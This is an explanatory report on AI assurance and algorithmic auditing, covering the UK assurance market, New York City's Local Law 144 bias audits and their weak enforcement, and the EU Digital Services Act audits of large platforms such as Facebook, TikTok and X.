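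No newer count has replaced the 2024 figures. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats them and notes that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, published in June 2026 by the British technology trade association techUK, still uses the 2024 estimate of the market's value. In 2024 DSIT thought the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. A year later it raised that figure to £18.8 billion, assuming that the barriers to wider adoption of AI come down.

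Three large accounting firms, Deloitte, EY and PwC, have also said they were preparing to launch AI assurance services, according to *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) in the *Financial Times*. One new service at a firm of that size could lead to many audits without adding to a count of firms.

There is less information about other countries. DSIT says the British market is larger than those of the United States, Germany and France relative to the size of each economy, but this comparison does not give the number of firms in those three countries. Elsewhere the evidence consists of individual projects. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government, and the Ada Lovelace Institute says that public bodies with the power to carry out such audits have used it sparingly. In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation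 began a pilot that pairs assurance providers with organisations using generative AI.

### Why the British market is smaller than it could be

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* concludes that supply and demand for AI assurance are both below their potential, and attributes this to four problems familiar from economic theory. One is information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows things that the other cannot check. Another is positive externalities, which are benefits to people other than the buyer. For example, if an audit makes a hiring tool fairer, job applicants gain without paying for it. The other two are uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failures.

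DSIT's 2025 roadmap names four practical obstacles for third-party firms.

1. **Quality.** Customers cannot easily tell a good audit from a poor one. Technical standards are still developing, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. DSIT's 2024 report also cites a World Privacy Forum review in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics.
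2. **Skills.** An auditor may need to understand machine learning, law and technical standards, as well as the sector where the system operates. Firms mostly train their own auditors because suitable courses are scarce or expensive.
3. **Access to information.** Companies worry about exposing trade secrets or weakening security. Some also keep such poor records that they would struggle to supply what an auditor needs.
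4. **Innovation.** Auditors need new methods as AI changes, but they have few places to develop them with the companies that build it.

The government decided to start with auditors' qualifications. It also considered accrediting audit firms and certifying audit processes, but judged the market too immature for either to deliver its full benefits. It promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. In June 2026, techUK said the field still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set standards. By September, techUK's *One year on* reported that a consortium chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, was working to develop the profession.

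A count of audits would mean less where customers cannot judge audit quality, because a thorough audit and a superficial one would each count as one.

### Reviews of published audit studies

Academic audits are easier to count because researchers publish them. Jack Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) reviewed 62 audits and sorted them by method, target, domain and objective. Birhane and colleagues later collected 341 papers published between 2018 and 2022. The two reviews searched different places and used different criteria, so their totals don't show how much auditing grew.

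Some of the 341 papers did not audit an AI system. These include "meta-commentary", meaning papers that propose audit methods or criticise auditing as a practice. Others examined datasets, or the wider setting in which a public agency uses an algorithm.

The search also missed audits. Birhane and colleagues read through the proceedings of seven computing conferences and ran keyword searches in two large digital libraries. When a keyword in one library returned more than 500 results, they looked only at the 500 the search engine ranked most relevant. They left out general science journals and specialist journals in economics and sociology. Their sample therefore excludes a well-known 2019 audit in *Science*, in which Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in an algorithm used to manage patients' health care.

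Bias is the most common concern in these papers. Among audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mention some form of the word "bias", 21.2% mention "fairness" and 14% mention "accountability". The word "accountability" appears in 9% of abstracts for dataset audits and in a third of those for studies of wider settings, though there were only 15 such studies. Words in an abstract are a rough measure of a study's aims, but the pattern fits Birhane and colleagues' broader complaint that academics tend to measure a system's faults without demanding that anybody correct them.

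Several papers can also examine the same system. Ten papers about TikTok would add ten to a literature count but cover only one platform. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, notes that existing audits may concentrate on a few platforms, Western countries and English.

Findings can also go out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), researchers tried to repeat earlier audits that had used automated accounts to see what the platform recommended. Missing code and video data made this difficult, and the platform had changed. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, far more than in the earlier studies. Even audits started a few days apart can produce different results because the popular videos have changed. A cumulative count of papers therefore overstates how much anyone knows about the systems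 now in use.

### Which kinds of audit lead to accountability

Birhane and colleagues also studied which audits have consequences, looking closely at 16 organisations outside academia: six civil society groups, three law firms, three consulting agencies, two news outlets and two government bodies. They judged that journalists had the most impact, and found that civil society groups often achieved results through the courts. In Idaho, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had determined. The effects of academic audits were often unclear at publication, and those of commercial audits were mostly unclear or unstated.

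Auditors whose work had consequences tended to name a specific target, make specific demands and reach people who could act on them. Birhane and colleagues thought these features mattered more than whether the auditor worked under contract or examined the system before its release.

This evidence shows that an audit can have consequences, but it is a less reliable guide to how often audits do. The two news outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, were among the most prominent in the field, and including less successful journalists would have lowered the average. Confidentiality leads to an undercount of consultants' impact, because a client that quietly fixes its software after an audit leaves no public trace. Birhane and colleagues also counted media coverage as impact, which favours auditors whose job is to attract it.

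### Coverage and the missing denominator

For most of the field, researchers know neither how many AI systems have been audited nor how many could have been, so they can't calculate how common audits are.

In New York City, for example, the Ada Lovelace Institute and its partner Data & Society could identify only about 20 employers that had completed and published an audit under the city's hiring law. They had no count of the employers that use the software the law covers. The table applies invented figures to those 20 audits.

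| Share of audited employers that publish | If 200 employers use the software | If 2,000 employers use it |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10% audited | 1% audited |
| One in ten | 100% audited | 10% audited |

The same 20 audits could therefore mean that nearly everyone has had an audit or that hardly anyone has. Counting employers is also complicated, because one employer may use several tools and hundreds of employers may use the same one.

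The total number of companies or systems that could be audited is easier to establish where a law covers only a few companies. The European Commission names each platform that must undergo an audit under the Digital Services Act, and only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. The AI Act's database of high-risk systems should eventually help count a much larger group, including hiring software, but it will not show how many of them have had an external audit.

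## Compliance checks of New York City's bias audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial software. The City Council passed it in late 2021 to curb discrimination by automated hiring tools, and it took effect in July 2023 after the city delayed it twice. Academics, the American Civil Liberties Union and state auditors have since examined how employers comply with it, making it the best-measured case of compulsory bias auditing.

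### What employers have to do

The law bans employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people unless they meet three conditions.

1. An independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year. The audit has to compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. It can leave out age and disability.
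2. The employer has published a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website.
3. The employer has told candidates that it uses such a tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses.

The notice must also tell candidates that they can ask for a different selection process. But in *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, Wright and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability. Many people can therefore avoid the tool only by not applying.

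Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor, but the law places no duties on vendors, largely because the city has no jurisdiction over companies based elsewhere. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost up to $547,500 a year. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

An auditor counts as independent if it has no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome of the audit. The law requires no licence and sets no professional standard for auditors. Some employers had their own staff do early audits, on the grounds that a different department was independent enough. This is hard to reconcile with the law, since the employer pays those staff.

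### How a tool falls outside the law

The law applies only to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, has defined this phrase narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's score, ranking or label alone;
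- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached by other means, such as a recruiter's opinion.

These tests depend on how the employer organises its hiring, so the law can cover a piece of software at one company but not at another. Suppose two firms rent the same tool for ranking CVs. One gives the ranking 60% of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 40%, so it needs an audit. The other weights them equally and doesn't need one, as long as it never uses the ranking to overrule the recruiter. Each firm decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

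For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the city's final draft of the rules. Many civil society groups wanted to delete the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. People who knew the drafting process told the researchers that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

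### How auditors calculate an impact ratio

The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each group, the auditor calculates a selection rate if the tool picks candidates or a scoring rate if it only scores them, then compares the rates across groups.

- **Selection rate** = applicants in the group whom the tool selects ÷ all applicants in the group
- **Scoring rate** = applicants in the group who score above the median for the whole sample ÷ all applicants in the group
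- **Impact ratio** = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

Selection here means reaching the next stage, not necessarily getting the job.

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75. This is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so American regulators would generally regard it as evidence of "adverse impact", a disparity that the employer may have to justify even if it never meant to discriminate. If the tool had selected eight more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

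The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and its critics consider the threshold arbitrary. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 may have a lawful explanation, such as a genuine job requirement, and one with a ratio of 0.85 may still be discriminating. Local Law 144 sets no passing score, but it uses the formulas a discrimination investigator would use, so an employer that publishes a low ratio gives potential evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

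### The search for published audits

Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, but did not apply for jobs. The researchers then verified the findings and wrote to the employers, which revealed two audits the students had missed.

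| Employers | Number checked | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so compliance may differ among other employers, such as restaurants and warehouses.

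It is tempting to conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law, but the study can't show that. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer may:

- use no automated tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit but have chosen not to publish it;
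- have sent the notice to applicants by email or post;
- have published the documents somewhere hard to find.

When an employer posts no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it uses no tool covered by the law, which is legal, or is hiding a bad audit, which is illegal. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can therefore count only the employers that comply.

Compliance depends heavily on employers' own judgement of whether the law covers them. Of the 26 employers that completed a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered, so a published audit doesn't prove that the law required one.

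Applicants would struggle to find and use these documents. The students often ran out of time, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. Only 31% of the documents they flagged as possible audit reports were actually audit reports, and none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### Why low ratios may go unpublished

Some of the 18 employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so there were 13 different reports. These contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. However, people in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate this rule. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

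Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because a city fine is unlikely and fairly small, while a low ratio could help an applicant win a much more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down its audit before the students began their search. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't reply to the researchers, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York. The evidence is consistent with employers publishing mainly favourable audits, but doesn't prove that they do.

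Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 employers and vendors. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This looks less favourable than Wright and colleagues' nine low ratios out of 386, but the findings are compatible because Wright and colleagues' 13 reports contained about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. All the low ratios in *Auditing the Audits* came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

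Gerchick and colleagues found a new 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year. Some employers and auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The city keeps no public archive, so anyone who wants to follow a tool's results over time has to save copies of the reports.

### What the auditors said about their work

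Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, many of whom carried out these audits or helped companies prepare for them. Most interviewees approved of the law's aims but didn't think it worked well.

Getting the data was a major obstacle for auditors. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often has the records, and confidentiality agreements between the two sometimes kept auditors from seeing them. One auditor called the vendor the only adversary in the process and said the team had to be aggressive to get what it needed.

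The records often lacked the applicants' race or sex. Some clients had chosen not to collect this information because it was sensitive, and then argued that their tool could not be biased. The city's rules forbid auditors to guess the missing information, but interviewees said the guessing continued, often based on names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

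One auditor compared clients' reactions to bad results to the stages of grief, beginning with the claim that they must have sent the wrong data. The same auditor warned that the city gave almost no guidance on which records to include, so a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors denied doing this themselves. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, employers may exclude certain periods from the data but must disclose that they have done so. Readers still can't tell from this disclosure how the omission changed the ratios.

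Auditors also have commercial reasons to keep clients happy. Many had worked with these clients before, and some sold advice that paid better than the audits. Two interviewees thought the payment itself might compromise independence. Others favoured looser rules, and one argued that helping clients organise their data improved audits. A few firms refused to call themselves auditors because they wanted to give advice and thought auditors shouldn't.

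The interviewees saw some benefits. One said that the audits had led clients to document their AI systems and had given other staff the confidence to comment on how the company used them. These are the impressions of people who sell audits and related services, and the researchers did not interview the clients.

Firms can automate the audit's calculations, but the problems with the data remain. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built for this law. They list data requirements, data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the difficulties they met.

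### What a published impact ratio can show

An impact ratio shows how differently a tool treated two groups in one set of data. If the data are complete and come from the employer's own applicants, a ratio of 0.75 for women is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't explain the gap. The tool may penalise career breaks that have no bearing on the job, or a smaller share of the women may hold a licence that the job requires. A high ratio doesn't mean that the tool works well, because software that chose applicants at random would also have a ratio close to 1 in a large enough sample.

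Impact ratios can also mislead when groups are small. If a tool selects three of ten applicants from one group and two of ten from another, the ratio is 0.67, but the difference is one person. The city therefore lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The rule avoids misleading figures but makes audits least likely to reveal bias against the smallest groups.

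Missing information about applicants causes more widespread uncertainty. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several had more applicants with unknown details than with known ones. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the most extreme selection rates that each group could have had:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

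highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

In the example above, suppose another 200 applicants had not stated their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate would be 12% (120 ÷ 1,000) if the tool rejected them all and 32% (320 ÷ 1,000) if it selected them all. With the men's rate still at 20%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6, while the published ratio would be 0.75.

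On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%. That is still large, given that some vendors present their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

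The figures may also have little to do with the employer that published them. The rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, as 16% of the reports did. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

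For scoring tools, the formula itself can hide a disparity, because few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 800 women, and 540 men and 360 women score above the median. The scoring rates are 54% and 45%, so the ratio for women is 0.83. But the employer interviews only the 180 applicants with the highest scores, of whom 130 are men and 50 are women. At that cut-off the rates are 13% and 6.25%, and the ratio is 0.48, but the employer would have to publish only the 0.83.

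Applicants also can't compare the software's impact ratios with those of human recruiters, who may be more or less biased, because employers don't have to publish ratios for their recruiters. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, since nobody knows how many tools went unaudited or how many unfavorable audits went unpublished.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

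In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a report on how the DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective".

The agency relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, according to a software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. One reason may be that complaints did not reach the agency. The state's auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, and operators routed only three of them correctly. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law and would gain from stricter enforcement.

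Even a working helpline would miss many violations. Applicants usually learn about a hiring tool from the employer's notice, so employers that ignore the law entirely are the least likely to attract complaints.

The agency had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The city has not confirmed these violations, and one company may account for several. Still, the gap suggests that the agency's review was superficial. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller blamed the agency's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

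The DCWP had found the 32 companies through lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review did not cover employers that had published nothing. The agency had done little to look for violations when it told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller found that the agency had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could fix part of the problem without changing the law.

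### What the city has changed

The DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff to handle complaints, track each complaint from start to finish, and explain how to file one. It also agreed to consult the technology office, ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate, and monitor whether employers renew their audits every year.

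The city has promised to handle complaints better, but Timko and Schmidt report that the agency declined to study why it received so few or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations that the state's auditors had found, though it might review some of them.

The agency has more resources in 2026 than it had during the audit. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. The commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and his early priorities include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As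 AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

These changes make enforcement more likely, but they are not enforcement cases under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no such case when they published in 2025, and Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement during the audit period as rare and poorly documented. An August 2026 briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still singled out the Comptroller's report as the New York development employers should know about. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. If the study required employers to disclose which tools they use, it could show how many employers use automated employment decision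 tools, a number researchers have lacked since 2023.

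## Audit reports of large online platforms in the European Union

The European Commission publishes a list of the services that must undergo an audit under the EU's Digital Services Act, so researchers can tell which reports are missing. In New York, researchers who found no audit on an employer's website could not tell whether the employer needed one. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 23 of the 25 services on the EU list had published a report by December 2025. The other two, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, were added to the list in mid-2024, so their reports may not yet have been due.

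These reports are the largest public collection of compulsory external audits that cover algorithms. They include checks on recommender systems, the software that selects which posts or videos a user sees.

### What Article 37 requires

Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit* reproduces the article that creates the duty. The European Commission's delegated regulation adds the procedure.

1. **Designation.** The Commission designates the services that pass the threshold of 45 million users. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that it added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026. ChatGPT counts as a search engine and has 159 million EU users, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining VLOSE*. The first audited period starts four months after designation, and the auditor has a year from then to finish, so ChatGPT's first audit should be ready by about the end of 2027.
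2. **Choice of auditor.** The platform, which pays for the audit, also chooses the auditor and checks whether it is independent. The auditor may not sell the platform related services for 12 months before or after the audit, do the job for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The firm that audits the platform's accounts is eligible.
3. **Information.** The platform describes its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, such as how many hours count as "timely". It must also give the auditor access to data, staff, premises and test environments.
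4. **Testing.** The auditor examines the controls and other evidence for every obligation. It must test an algorithm if it has "reasonable doubts" about compliance, and otherwise decides for itself whether a test is necessary.
5. **Conclusions.** For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with a high but not absolute level of confidence. "Positive with comments" still means that the platform complied. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion has to explain why.
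6. **Reply.** Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform answers the recommendations within a month in an "audit implementation report".

Financial auditors can give a "qualified" opinion, which approves the accounts except for a stated problem. The Digital Services Act has no equivalent, so a platform that fails one minor duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails dozens.

### The published rounds

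The first 19 reports appeared in late 2024. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat and Google Search. KPMG audited TikTok and AliExpress, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn and Booking.com. X hired the consultancy FTI. A year later, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

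KPMG has systematically read the audit reports from both complete rounds, although it is also one of the auditors. The table shows the number of reports with each overall opinion in 2024, calculated from KPMG's percentages.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
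| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in 2024 instead of 16, probably because it includes the two reports that contained negative conclusions but gave no overall opinion.

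Most platforms therefore fail overall even though they pass on most individual duties. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion in 2025. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024, but it had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025.

KPMG describes the change between the two years as a steady improvement, which may be right. But the percentages for individual obligations exclude cases where the auditor reached no conclusion, and the 2025 figures include four services that were new to the process. Some results also got worse. For example, the share of negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% for the obligation to tell people promptly what happened to content they had reported.

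X's overall audit opinion in 2025 does not fit the Commission's formula. KPMG found no negative conclusion on any obligation, yet the auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations.

The third round of reports is still appearing. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) noted on 1 December that some documents were not yet public, and nobody has published a count of the opinions. In this round, FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. The site had again refused to verify the age of all visitors, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument, but an auditor cannot force the platform to change.

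### Facebook's alternative to the personalised feed

Article 27 requires platforms with several ways of ranking content to let users switch between them at any time. Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one option that does not use profiling, meaning predicting a person's interests or behaviour from their data. Facebook's 2024 report shows how an auditor checked whether the platform met these duties.

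Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY set its audit criteria by copying out the law and adding Meta's definitions of terms where Meta had supplied them. EY's contract with Meta excluded "opinions of legal interpretation", and the audit report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

EY then inspected the service and found that the control was "directly and easily accessible from the online interface", as quoted in *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026). The quoted test shows that a user could select another option, but not how the feed changed afterwards. The paper describes the outcome as positive. A positive conclusion carries no recommendations, so Meta did not have to reply on this point.

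Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's option without profiling was "non-sticky", meaning the user's choice did not last. Holznagel thinks this probably breaks the law, and notes that EY did not mention it as a problem. EY could have checked whether the setting lasted after a user closed the app, but the contract excluded questions of legal interpretation, such as whether the law requires the choice to last.

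In the 2025 round, no service received a negative conclusion on its duties for recommender systems. The year before, 13% to 25% of conclusions were negative, depending on the provision. KPMG still found that many platforms gave too little detail about how much weight their systems put on different factors. Negative conclusions may have disappeared because platforms improved their controls and documents, without improving how the recommender options work for users.

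### Documents and samples in audits of changing systems

*Beyond the Checkbox*, by Solarova and colleagues, compares how auditors handled three duties that depend on algorithms, using the 2024 audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the system recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change | Checked that the control existed and was easy to find | Could not establish that the options worked throughout the audited period |
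| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users had stated | Left age checks unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
| Target no adverts using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that a contract made the data controller responsible | Checked that the system blocked adverts containing banned keywords |

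The auditors measured different things, so their conclusions do not show which platform complied best. Solarova and colleagues also found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its evidence, while the other platforms passed despite similar gaps in the evidence. Under the delegated regulation, a negative conclusion should mean that the auditor is reasonably sure the platform broke the rule. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditor should say so and reach no conclusion. The European Commission wanted the reports to offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny", but readers who compared these four could judge TikTok more harshly because its auditor was open about the gaps in its evidence.

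The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of historical financial information. They inspected documents and code, watched staff carry out procedures, interviewed managers, asked outsiders for confirmation and repeated some procedures themselves. These methods suit a payment system, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. But a recommender system keeps learning from new data and treats each user differently, so auditors can learn little about other users or the following month by checking one account on one day.

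Documents also describe what a system is designed to do, which may differ from what it does. For example, a list of banned keywords can stop an advertiser from naming an illness, but the advertising system may still find people with that illness from the videos they watch.

Sampling is difficult for similar reasons. The delegated regulation requires samples that reflect how a service personalises content, but users differ in language, location, age and viewing history, and the system changes during the audited year. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research showing that auditors' sampling methods varied widely and some firms relied heavily on the platforms' self-reported data.

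They propose adding tests with simulated users. In their example, automated accounts would pose as people aged 14 to 17 or 18 to 25, with the same range of interests. After building up a viewing history, each account would use the platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor would then compare how many adverts matched each group's interests.

The proposed rule for interpreting the results is too harsh on the platform. Under this rule, the platform is judged to profile minors unless the minors see significantly fewer matching adverts than the adults do. With few accounts, a real difference could fail to reach statistical significance, and the platform would still be judged to profile minors. An advert for make-up may also appear because the current video is about make-up, which requires no profile of the viewer.

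Solarova and colleagues also acknowledge that such tests are hard to build, that simulated users behave unlike real people, and that other researchers often struggle to repeat the results. They would therefore keep the conventional audit for matters such as security and governance. Their evidence is limited because they saw only the public versions of the reports and did not include X, whose auditor was more critical.

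The delegated regulation already allows the tests they want. Its preamble mentions simulated environments, automated data collection and adversarial testing, in which the auditor tries to make the system fail. Auditors are required to use these methods only if they have reasonable doubts.

### Why the auditors were cautious

The auditors had few agreed benchmarks. The law uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without defining them, so platforms chose their own definitions. Facebook's first report disclosed that the platform allowed itself 72 hours to handle a complaint and restricted users for frequently posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year. Holznagel considers the seven-violation threshold surprisingly lenient, but values the disclosure.

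He argues that auditors must judge compliance with the law, not with the platform's interpretation of it. The delegated regulation partly supports the auditors, because it requires them to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. But it also lets them criticise those benchmarks in a "positive with comments" conclusion, so they did not have to accept Meta's definitions without comment.

The duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or children, are even less precise. In 2025 auditors gave a positive conclusion without comments on the duty to reduce these risks in only 30% of cases. They gave a positive conclusion with comments in 43%, found non-compliance in 9% and reached no conclusion in 17%. Albert found that the first round's recommendations were mostly about procedure. Platforms must assess the risks of an important new feature before launching it.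 Three auditors, for example, advised their clients to write clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular launch had needed an assessment.

KPMG also thinks more guidance is needed. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now measure themselves against them. Auditors can therefore assess the protection of minors against a benchmark the platform did not write.

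Auditors had little time in the first round. The audited period began in August 2023 and they had a year to finish, but the delegated regulation did not appear in the Official Journal until February 2024.

The firms also limited the assurance they gave. EY's report on YouTube offers no assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. EY said this was because algorithms may not work consistently and may contain their programmers' biases. It is fair to warn readers about these problems, but they are also a good reason to test the algorithms.

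The most consequential limit is that auditors sometimes give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises this in many cases, on the grounds that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. For this reason, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook in 2024, including those on protecting minors and assessing systemic risks. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

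Holznagel finds no basis for this in Article 37. EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully, so the auditor did not lack access. Holznagel thinks an investigation should count as a reason for doubt and so lead to more testing.

### X's reply to a critical audit

Contrary to the coalition's advice, FTI reached conclusions on systemic risk even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023. Some of these conclusions were negative. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had assessed the risks from its use of data separately, but never gave FTI the document.

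FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a way to reduce risk. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risk.

X refused to carry out these recommendations. In its published reply, it cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO for the next audit, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

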